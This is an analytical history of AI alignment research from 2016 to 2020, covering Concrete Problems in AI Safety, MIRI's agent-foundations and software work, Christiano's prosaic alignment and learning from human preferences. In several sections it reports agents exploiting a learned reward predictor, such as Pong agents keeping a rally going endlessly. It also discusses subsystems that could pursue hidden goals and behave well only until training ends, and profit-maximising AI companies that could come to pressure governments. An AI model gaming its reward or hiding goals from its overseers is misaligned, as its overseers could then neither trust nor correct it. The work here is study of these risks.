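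A robot with the right objective can still do harm while it learns. Safe exploration means trying new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem, distributional shift, arises when the robot works somewhere unlike where it was trained. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash someone's pet with soap.

Amodei and colleagues treated these failures as general problems, rather than leaving them to each product's engineers, because a solution for one system might work for another. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. They too were looking for principles that cover many systems, but their principles concern how designs go wrong, and an experimenter can test them without knowing what an ideal agent would do.

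Side effects show what that work involves. If a designer penalises the robot for any difference between the room's present and starting states, the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but stopping suddenly can do harm when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer also has to choose a measure of difference, which could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

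Another idea uses a measure from information theory called empowerment,

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

where $A$ is the agent's choice of actions, $S'$ is the later state of the world, and $I$ is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. An agent in a locked room has low empowerment, and a key raises it. A penalty on empowerment might therefore keep the robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. An agent also gets the maximum score if someone nearby merely writes down everything it does. Amodei and colleagues still found it encouraging that such a simple formula captures a general notion of influence.

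Amodei and colleagues also asked how a system could make reliable predictions in unfamiliar surroundings without a complete model of them. Suppose an engineer assumes only that $y = \langle w, x \rangle + v$, where the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ plus noise $v$ that averages zero whatever the inputs are. The noise can otherwise take any form. That is enough to work out the weights, which remain the best ones even if the system later meets a different mix of inputs. So a partial theory can support a useful guarantee, as long as what the engineer assumed is true. They didn't know whether such methods could cope with the complex situations modern machine learning has to handle.

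*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described MIRI's research as more philosophical than its own and not much concerned with modern machine learning. It described its own experiments as likely to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks". One proposed experiment was to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and see whether it could recognise its own uncertainty on noisy or accented speech. This would be useful whatever form advanced AI takes. How much it would reduce the danger from very powerful systems depends on whether those systems fail in similar ways. A failure that appears only in a system clever enough to deceive its designers would not show up in a speech recogniser. It is also unclear whether the paper's list of five problems fits accidents that have already happened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with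 real cases, looking for difficulties that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI, too, worked on more than ideal agents. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposed eight research topics about systems that learn. These included how to build a system that helps its overseer judge its work, limits its side effects, or stops once it has achieved a goal well enough. The paper left highly reliable agent design to the 2014 agenda. It said that it overlapped a fair amount with *Concrete Problems* and that some of its topics came out of conversations with Christiano.

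One topic starts from an old story about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks in its pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it had only learnt to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect when its training data lacked a kind of case, such as a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and refer that case to a person.

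Existing methods could do part of this. An active learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples and requests human labels for cases that would rule some of them out. If a person labels a sunny picture "American", the learner can discard the brightness hypothesis. But the guarantees for such methods usually assume either that the possible hypotheses are very simple or that new cases resemble the training examples, and the second assumption could fail if the Soviets started disguising their tanks. Another method gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which Taylor and colleagues thought too weak for uses where a single error could be disastrous. They wanted guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period, and solutions that would keep working in systems far more capable than any that existed.

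The agenda is good evidence that MIRI was hedging. If its researchers had been sure that only a theory of ideal reasoning could help, they would have had little reason to spend time on classifiers. But they still demanded near-certainty, which is harder to reach by experiment than anything Amodei and colleagues proposed.

### The case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Christiano set out his own argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. He called AGI "prosaic" if it can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it with known learning algorithms, more computing power and a lot of adjustment.

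He thought such a system would most likely come from reinforcement learning, and that nobody knew how to use it to carry out human wishes. Engineers could only train for something easy to calculate. His example was a company run entirely by software that learns to maximise profit. While such companies were weak, laws and shareholders could control them. As they grew stronger, they might get better at making cheap goods, but also at influencing governments and extorting people.

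People could respond by restricting powerful systems, but anyone who ignored the restrictions would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might soon overtake everyone else. Christiano guessed that humanity would probably get through this, but with an unacceptably high chance of disaster. Because defectors would have this advantage, he wanted aligned AI to be competitive with unaligned AI. MIRI was more willing to settle for an aligned AI with very narrow abilities, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

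Christiano argued that researchers would learn little by waiting to study prosaic AGI until it exists. By definition, prosaic AGI involves no new insight into intelligence, so building it would mostly fill in details. Even if each possible design needs its own alignment method, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being used, researchers who work on that design today have a 25% chance of doing relevant work. Knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive, a modest gain compared with having years more to work.

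The argument also needs prosaic AGI to be reasonably likely. Christiano put the chance above 10%. He thought that someone in 1990 who had to describe a workable AGI design could easily have given a 10–20% probability to the same family of methods, and that learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well since then. He also thought alignment research matters most if powerful AI comes soon, and that early AI is especially likely to be prosaic. An hour of research might matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI comes within 15 years. Even if AGI needed a new idea, it would probably use many of the same techniques and share some of their problems.

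The argument holds whether agency has no simple theory or has one that nobody finds in time. It becomes much weaker only if researchers find the theory early and engineers then build AI quite differently because of it. MIRI's 2014 agenda had also allowed for AI built without such a theory, but some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning it was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

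Christiano answered that a claim of infeasibility has to rule out every method anyone might think of, and that no existing argument came close. He thought that if the claim were true, strong evidence for it would be valuable, because people would know they had to coordinate to avoid building such systems. His reply gives good reason to doubt infeasibility, but the same reasoning also casts doubt on the view that no theory of agency could be useful. It also leaves open how hard the problem is. Christiano conceded that no alignment proposal was ready to implement, and that researchers didn't yet know which experiments to run for the most appealing ones.

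### Learning from human preferences

Seven months later, he and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, with working code, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise when done but can't define with a formula or demonstrate themselves. They trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games, and hid the real score from the agent in most tests.

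The agent acts, and a person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour that the person prefers. The agent trains on these predicted rewards while the person goes on comparing new clips. If $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, the predictor's estimate of the chance that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

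$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

If the rewards in clip 1 add up to 3 and those in clip 2 to 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person chooses clip 1. Training then adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%. They trained several predictors, usually three, and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, though on some tasks this made the results worse.

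The formula treats the person's choices as resulting from a hidden score for behaviour, much as the expected-utility rule treats an agent's choices as resulting from utilities. The method therefore applies a simple model of choice to the human judge, but it assumes nothing about how the trained agent makes decisions.

Contractors compared 700 pairs of clips for most of the simulated robots and 5,500 for each Atari game. A typical pair took them three to five seconds, so each test with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The agents got feedback on less than 1% of what they did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

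With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. The Atari results were more uneven. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than training the standard algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never learnt to finish the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

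Christiano and colleagues then taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that an untrained person could have taught the robot to do this.

One of the accidents on the cleaning-robot list also occurred in the experiments. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learnt only part of the real reward, and the agents exploited what it had missed. In Pong, some agents learnt to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because people could penalise the odd behaviour once it appeared. This works only if people can see that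 the behaviour is wrong. If they can't tell which of two clips is better, as may have happened in Q*bert, the predictor has little to learn from. Nobody had yet tested the method on a system that understood its task better than its judges did.

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained an agent to imitate an expert, then used comparisons to improve on the imitation. An agent that only imitates can't do much better than the person it copies. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) interview with him. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies still train chatbots with descendants of the method, in which people or other AI models compare possible answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

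The method has therefore proved useful to engineers, unlike AIXI. But Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that pragmatic alignment research helped the three leading AGI companies make their systems more capable, until the difference between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. If he is right, this research also reduced the time available to find a theory of agency.

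### Reasoning that the designers did not write

Reward changes a network during training, but the trained network need not have reward as its goal. In an online exchange with the researcher Alex Turner, Christiano agreed that training can produce an agent that gets a lot of reward without trying to get it. People can learn from the comparisons how the agent behaves in the situations they have watched. To know what it would do elsewhere, they would need to know something about how it reasons.

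Jessica Taylor, who was first author on MIRI's machine-learning agenda, introduced two terms for this problem. Top-level reasoning is reasoning a system does in a way its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning is reasoning that the top level produces and that the designers, by default, do not understand as an algorithm.

In AlphaGo, the top level includes gradient descent, training through self-play, and a search through possible continuations of the game. The designers wrote these parts and knew why they worked. AlphaGo also has a neural network that suggests promising moves, and any reasoning inside that network is subsystem reasoning. This reasoning might include predicting what a move will lead to, but nobody wrote the rules for it. Taylor thought the top level explained most of AlphaGo's skill.

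She expected the balance to change in other systems. If a program learns video games by combining encoded strategies that have scored well, its designers understand the selection and the combining, but with enough computation, the reasoning inside the winning strategies would probably matter more. Taylor thought even Solomonoff induction would have this problem. Its top level, which compares programs by how well they predict, is clear, but the programs that come to dominate could contain reasoners with aims of their own.

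She used the distinction to reconstruct MIRI's main worry. On this view, the first AI systems able to change the world's course decisively will be good at choosing actions by their consequences. Ordinary AI development will not put that ability in the top level, so it will arise in a subsystem. That subsystem will probably have a more or less random goal, and a powerful system with a random goal would be catastrophic.

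People can try to escape this conclusion at several points. They could use AI only as a limited tool and leave the planning to humans, though this might be much less effective than an AI that plans for itself. They could hope that the top level stays in control, as it seemed to in AlphaGo. In his programme, Christiano accepts that the important reasoning may happen in a subsystem and looks for ways to align it anyway. MIRI wanted to find the principles of good reasoning and have engineers build AI on them.

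How far a theory of ideal agents applies to a system depends largely on where the system's reasoning happens. If it happens at the top level, designers can use the theory as a specification, as chess programmers can use Shannon's game tree. If it happens in a subsystem, designers don't write it, so they can't simply build the theory in. The theory would then describe the system only if training tends to produce something close to the ideal. That is a claim about neural networks, and theorems about ideal agents can't establish it on their own.

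Soares said he would be less worried if engineers had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI. His intuition was that good reasoning about consequences has a short description, and that people who knew it could design systems in which this reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". For this to happen, such a description must exist and engineers must adopt the theory. Another researcher in the discussion expected subsystems to become smarter than the top level while remaining a pile of hacks with no simple, complete description. Taylor pointed out that AlphaGo's search handles a little of the problem of logical uncertainty, though nobody needed a full theory of logical uncertainty to write the program. She thought engineers might continue to manage without one, while MIRI strongly expected that they wouldn't.

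### Dewey's estimates and Soares's reply

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, quantified these doubts. He and others at Open Philanthropy, where he led work on technical AI safety, had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research than the simple argument that people who don't understand what they are building will make dangerous mistakes. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He was much less sure that the research would produce something engineers could use.

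He thought there was roughly a 25% chance that highly reliable agent design would apply to early advanced AI. The work also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, which he took as further evidence against it. Given these doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He was also about 75% confident that other research, especially on training AI to reason as people do, was more promising. He therefore lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions. Multiplying 20% by the 25% chance that other research was not more promising would give only 5%, so he seems to have thought the theory could help even if another approach was better.

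His doubts were mostly about the application claim. He had found no case in which anyone used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished machine-learning researchers had called it a useful source of inspiration. He thought that if the theory was going to apply to advanced systems that resembled present ones, some early results should already apply to present ones. He admitted that researchers might not have tried hard enough.

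Dewey preferred the alternative of training an AI to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He borrowed Christiano's argument that the AI wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgement. An AI with even a rough model could tell that people don't want it to kill them, and it could ask when unsure. Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory caused unforeseen problems, some would appear in weaker systems first, while researchers could still respond. He made an exception for failures that appear only in very capable systems. The need for theory depends heavily on how common such failures are, because the less warning people get, the more they need to understand in advance.

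Soares replied in the comments on Dewey's post. He accepted most of the summary but said that the dangerous mistakes were ones that look small early in the design and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He did not expect AGI software to be free of bugs or to come with a proof of safety. He thought a careful team would most likely fail by getting stuck, perhaps with a plainly misaligned system that nobody could fix in a reasonable time.

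He also denied that MIRI chose its problems by imagining a particular disaster for each. He expected a better understanding of logical uncertainty, for example, to help with many kinds of failure. He suggested that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He offered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. He took the usefulness of probability theory and of Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation as a sign that AI is the kind of problem that has a basic theory.

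These examples are evidence that theory can help engineers, but they don't quite meet Dewey's request. He had asked for a complete account of reasoning that improved a real system, and Soares offered separate tools that each cover one part of reasoning. Soares wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed or had misunderstood each other about what a "basic insight" is. If MIRI needed only such tools, Dewey was holding its research to too high a standard, but it is also less clear why engineers would need a full theory of agency.

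Other commenters objected that Christiano's approach might have looked better by comparison only because fewer people had tried to find faults in it. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. For example, a logical inductor could be unreliable in ways similar to a neural network. He thought this was a good reason to work first on the difficulties that both approaches share.

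### Grants despite reservations

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while stating strong reservations about its research. It had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and had consulted its own technical advisers. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy concluded from the reviews as a whole that this research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, a conclusion it called particularly tentative.

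The four advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had all co-written *Concrete Problems*. One commenter on Dewey's post complained that they all came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly critical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Another commenter answered that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the institute. Dewey said the advisers' opinion was probably the most important evidence for his view that the work had too little support among researchers. Since the advisers had already chosen the rival programme, their opinion was weaker evidence than the same opinion from people with no stake in the question.

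Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work. He thought other AI researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so a donor could make a difference if it turned out to matter. He also thought it was worth continuing to find out whether it applied to advanced AI. He believed it would be a mistake to assign only a 1% chance that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was. However, he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from bringing more people into the field, and he thought other alignment research did that better. He considered MIRI's size about right and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. In October 2017, three months after his post, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because its research was very different from other safety work.

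## Deconfusion and the search for new foundations, 2017–2020

Two months after Open Philanthropy awarded the larger grant, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting new lines of research alongside its work on agent foundations. It wanted to hire about ten people over the next two years, mostly software engineers who could test its ideas in code.

MIRI had reached this plan by working backwards from a good outcome. It thought developers could align the first AGI only if they knew what problem each part of the system was solving and how the parts worked together. For most designs, it didn't expect anyone could gain that understanding afterwards without years of delay. So it thought someone had to find kinds of AI that people could understand, and leading developers had to choose them early. In 2014 MIRI had hoped that theory would help people judge whatever engineers built, but now it also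 hoped to change what they built.

### Becoming less confused

The new work had the same aim as the old. In a November 2018 update, Soares called this aim deconfusion, which he defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (MIRI, 2018). In one of his examples, a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is zero. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Georg Cantor later compared infinite collections by pairing off their members, a method students can learn without being as clever as he was. The whole numbers from 1 upwards pair off exactly with those from 9 upwards, so taking away eight members leaves a collection of the same size, and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer.

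His other example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, but conveying the intuitions that guided him took hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put those intuitions into three lines of mathematics, which other physicists could then build on quickly.

Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about words such as "optimisation" and "aiming". AlphaGo won't take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board, but he couldn't say what it would mean for a system to reason about the real world instead. It can't mean that the system has the true laws of physics among its hypotheses, since ancient people reasoned about the world without them. In some sense, a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest has a picture of the world and a chess program doesn't,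 but Soares did not know how to define that sense. He thought that stating the alignment problem precisely was a large part of solving it.

### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky illustrated this kind of research in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. Its characters have aeroplanes but not calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Beth, a mathematician, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso assumes that the pilot can steer. He is puzzled that Beth is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever, since nobody plans to launch spaceships from cannons. Beth agrees that nobody does, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy.

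Newton's theory gives the answer in one line. The ball needs a speed of $v = \sqrt{gR}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $R$ is the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 kilometres per second. In one second the ball falls 4.9 metres, and over 7.9 kilometres the ground curves away by the same amount, so the ball never gets closer to the ground. The same laws give the path of a rocket to the Moon.

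Beth's cannonball stands for MIRI's problem of how an agent can trust its successors. Her work on adding up many tiny vectors, her world's first step towards calculus, stands for logical uncertainty. She is not picturing a particular failure, such as a pilot who can't add vectors fast enough. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), had used the same comparison to make a point that Soares later made to Dewey, that MIRI did not have a particular disaster in mind for each problem.

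The dialogue explains well why useful research can look irrelevant. It is much weaker as evidence that MIRI's research was useful, because readers know that Beth's world has simple laws of motion to find, while it is disputed whether agency has simple laws. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that rocketry took more than mechanics. Finding a fuel powerful enough to lift a rocket and stable enough not to explode required chemistry, engineering and very dangerous trials. The dialogue also doesn't explain why Beth's colleagues can't launch some rockets, watch them miss and learn from that. MIRI's reason in the case of AI is that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, but this is a separate premise that the analogy doesn't support.

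### How compact the answer has to be

Beth concedes that much of a real rocket's shape and plumbing has no compact mathematical description. Soares made a similar concession directly, writing that most people at MIRI did not expect solutions to the alignment problem to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. Their strategy therefore did not depend on the solution reducing to a few equations.

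Some of the strategy does not need compact principles. Soares recalled that in 1998 even people who later became serious thinkers about AI risk made confused remarks such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could get past that stage by reading *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book made people less confused through a long series of arguments rather than a compact set of principles. Researchers could even become less confused about agency by discovering that it has no simple theory.

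But MIRI also wanted developers to be able to account for all the important computation inside an AGI, and people can check such an account only if it is far shorter than the system. MIRI wanted a new way of building AI that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent, so the method would have to rest on principles that hold across many tasks. Soares also thought researchers could resolve some confusions only after resolving others, and that a long enough chain of these could not be finished in time, however many people worked on it.

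MIRI's plan for sharing results also assumed that its work could be compressed to some degree. Soares was not troubled that other scientists ignored the early work, because he expected it to become much shorter and clearer, as Faraday's notes did when Maxwell reworked them. If the finished theory were as long as the notes, other researchers would gain little by waiting for it. The strategy could have worked with a theory many times longer than Maxwell's, but not with one as complicated as the systems it was meant to explain.

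### Judging progress from outside

Researchers who seek deconfusion judge a result by whether it lets people think clearly about something they couldn't before. Logical induction is impractical, but it excited Soares because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who co-wrote the 2010 paper on intelligibility, said that without the concept of deconfusion she would find most of MIRI's efforts "inane".

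This made progress hard to check. Soares admitted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments and little on demonstrations of what the new understanding let people do. He also thought that clearing up a confusion usually produces an answer that sounds obvious, which makes for an unimpressive paper.

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Soares and Garrabrant rated each year's progress from 1, "limited", to 5, "sizable", and compared it with what they had predicted. The area that includes logical uncertainty got a 5 in 2015 and 2016 and a 2 in 2017. In 2016 they had expected a 1 on how an agent can trust a smarter successor and gave themselves a 4, but they had expected a 3 on making systems tolerate errors and got a 1. They pointed out that a new grouping of the topics hid these mistakes by averaging them. Few research groups publish forecasts that can embarrass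 them like this. But the people giving the scores were leading the research, and they left out work that they didn't expect to publish soon. An outsider can therefore use the scores to judge whether progress surprised MIRI, but not whether the research deserved those scores.

### Alexei and Emmy

The public side of the research continued the 2014 agenda under a new name. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how an agent can reason well when it is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he learns about only from the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy lives inside her environment. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, so parts of it can copy, predict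 or change her. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide her difficulties into four overlapping problems.

Decision theory is the problem of choosing an action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose Emmy is a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. She has access to her own code and the code of her environment, which gives her whichever bill she takes. She searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x$, and if I take the $10, I get $y$". If she finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. If she searches for long enough, she always takes the $5, even though she would get more by taking the $10.

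The reason is that in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true of anyone who doesn't take the $10. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If $S$ has a proof, Emmy will find it and take the $5, which makes $S$ true, since she gets $5 and never takes the $10. Emmy's logical system can prove that if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, the result that stops an agent from trusting all its own proofs, the system can therefore prove $S$, so Emmy finds that proof and takes the $5.

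Emmy makes no logical error, and thinking for longer doesn't help her. Her belief about the $10 is true only because she acts on it. If she used probabilities instead, she would work out what to expect from taking the $10 by dividing the probability that she takes it and gets a given result by the probability that she takes it. If she is certain that she won't take it, this is zero divided by zero. Allowing for a small chance of hardware failure makes the division possible, but she may then reason that she would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had scrambled her circuits, which would be bad for other reasons.

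Making the agent sometimes act at random would give her real experience of each action, but that experience can mislead her. Suppose she applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read her code. She might get away with a random theft that no one could foresee, but she wouldn't get the job if she had a settled policy of stealing.

People take the $10 without any trouble. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making involves something researchers don't yet understand. That seems right, but the missing piece may not be simple. People might manage with a collection of habits that seldom leads them to reason about their own choices in this way.

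### Models, successors and parts

Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. AIXI learns by weighing complete hypotheses against the data, and this method comes with a strong guarantee about prediction. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/8, the learner's total loss, in bits, will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 3, however much data there is. But the stronger guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true, and an embedded agent like Emmy can't hold a complete description of a world that contains her. Without a true hypothesis, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and her estimate of a simple average may be wildly wrong. The world can also react to her model of it. For example, no map of a planned road can be accurate if the builders will read it and build the road somewhere else.

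Robust delegation is the problem of handing a task to a more intelligent successor, either another machine or the agent's own later self. People do a mild version of this when they plan a drive to a new city and leave their later selves to work out each step once they arrive. Delegation is harder when the successor's goal is slightly wrong, because optimising a measure tends to make it a worse guide to the real goal. A coach who picks basketball players only by height will be disappointed, and a strong enough optimiser may reach extreme cases where the measure is unrelated to the real goal.

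Jessica Taylor proposed one remedy in 2015, which is to optimise less hard. The agent starts from a set of actions that people trust, keeps the fraction $f$ that looks best, and picks one of those at random. If the average error across the trusted actions is $c$, the agent will overestimate the value of its choice by at most $c/f$ on average, because in the worst case all the error falls on the actions it kept. With $c$ at 0.02, the limit is 0.2 when the agent picks from the best 10% and 2 when it picks from the best 1%. People can therefore trade safety for performance by lowering $f$. However, nobody has a general way to choose the trusted set, and such an agent has no particular reason to give its successors the same restraint.

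Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. It includes MIRI's earlier worry about reasoning that nobody designed. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction but produced people who invented birth control. A subsystem with its own goals might behave well throughout training because it is waiting for training to end.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to argue that testing alone can't rule this out. Suppose a program must never print a 0, and nobody can read its code. It may print 1 a billion times and then print 0. The number of 1s an observer must see to be certain that an arbitrary program will never print 0 grows faster with the program's length than any computable function. This result is about arbitrary programs, and it doesn't establish that trained networks are anything like that hard to test.

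Demski and Garrabrant say that most alignment research resembles engineering and theirs is closer to science. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts. They argue convincingly that theories designed for Alexei, an agent separate from its environment, break down for Emmy, an agent that is part of its environment. But a list of unsolved problems can't show that a simple theory of agents like Emmy exists, and they deliberately leave open how much AI developers would need one.

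### An alternative to gradient descent

The other half of MIRI's research was the software programme, which the 2018 update describes only in outline. MIRI wanted to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start and could replace gradient descent. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, and to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about how parts of a program can fit together. They didn't need the new method to be as fast as gradient descent, and Soares warned that it would not be able to classify cat pictures any time soon.

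Soares believed that an AGI built on principles similar to those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if those systems became much more robust. The programme therefore did not rely on the application claim. Even if a theory of good reasoning doesn't describe the networks that gradient descent produces, engineers might still build systems that it does describe.

At the same time, MIRI decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a better understanding of alignment could also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is given as between 2 and 3. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy without making the computer faster, so nobody need hesitate to publish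 such work. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which its insights would resemble.

MIRI also kept its research private for more ordinary reasons, because writing for outsiders took time and researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares expected substantial drawbacks: it would be harder to recruit people and get useful criticism, and harder for donors to know whether the work deserved their money.

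### Three years of reports

MIRI continued to receive funding for a while anyway. It spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017. By late 2018 it had added two researchers towards its goal of ten, and it described some of its recent public results as relatively small compared with two papers it was about to finish (MIRI, 2018). A year later, it reported spending of around $6 million and said its research team would soon reach 20 (MIRI, 2019). *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) records a complaint from donors that they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

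In the 2019 report, Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He felt less confused each week than the week before. He described realising, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so long repairing his own concepts, but he expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon".

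In December 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because it had moved staff out of the city during the pandemic. That figure covers the whole institute, including agent foundations, and MIRI did not say how much the project had cost.

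The sequence of reports is a small test of deconfusion as a measure of progress. Feeling steadily less confused did not predict results, even for the person best placed to judge. The feeling can still have some value, since it may have been accurate about concepts that turned out not to be enough, but it is a poor basis for asking outsiders for funding.

Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. The failure did not make MIRI's leaders more optimistic about the methods other groups preferred, and they said their next projects were unlikely to resemble those methods. So their rejection of prosaic alignment had not depended only on having something better. MIRI did not turn to policy for several more years.

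### What one failure can show

Soares was unsure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be inherently hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Bad execution would be almost no evidence about whether agency is simple. Inherent difficulty would count mainly against the timing claim, because a short theory can still take a century to find. A flaw in the theory would count more against the existence claim, though a different theory could still be right.

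Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much the failure should change anyone's mind. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a simple theory of agency exists. They think a project like this would fail 95% of the time if there is no such theory and 85% of the time if there is one, since most ambitious research fails anyway. After the failure, the probability that a theory exists is

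$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.47.$$

Confidence in a simple theory of agency has fallen from 50% to 47% after one project's failure. Success would have raised it to 75%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 25%, but the failures of ten projects by the same people with similar ideas would not be independent.

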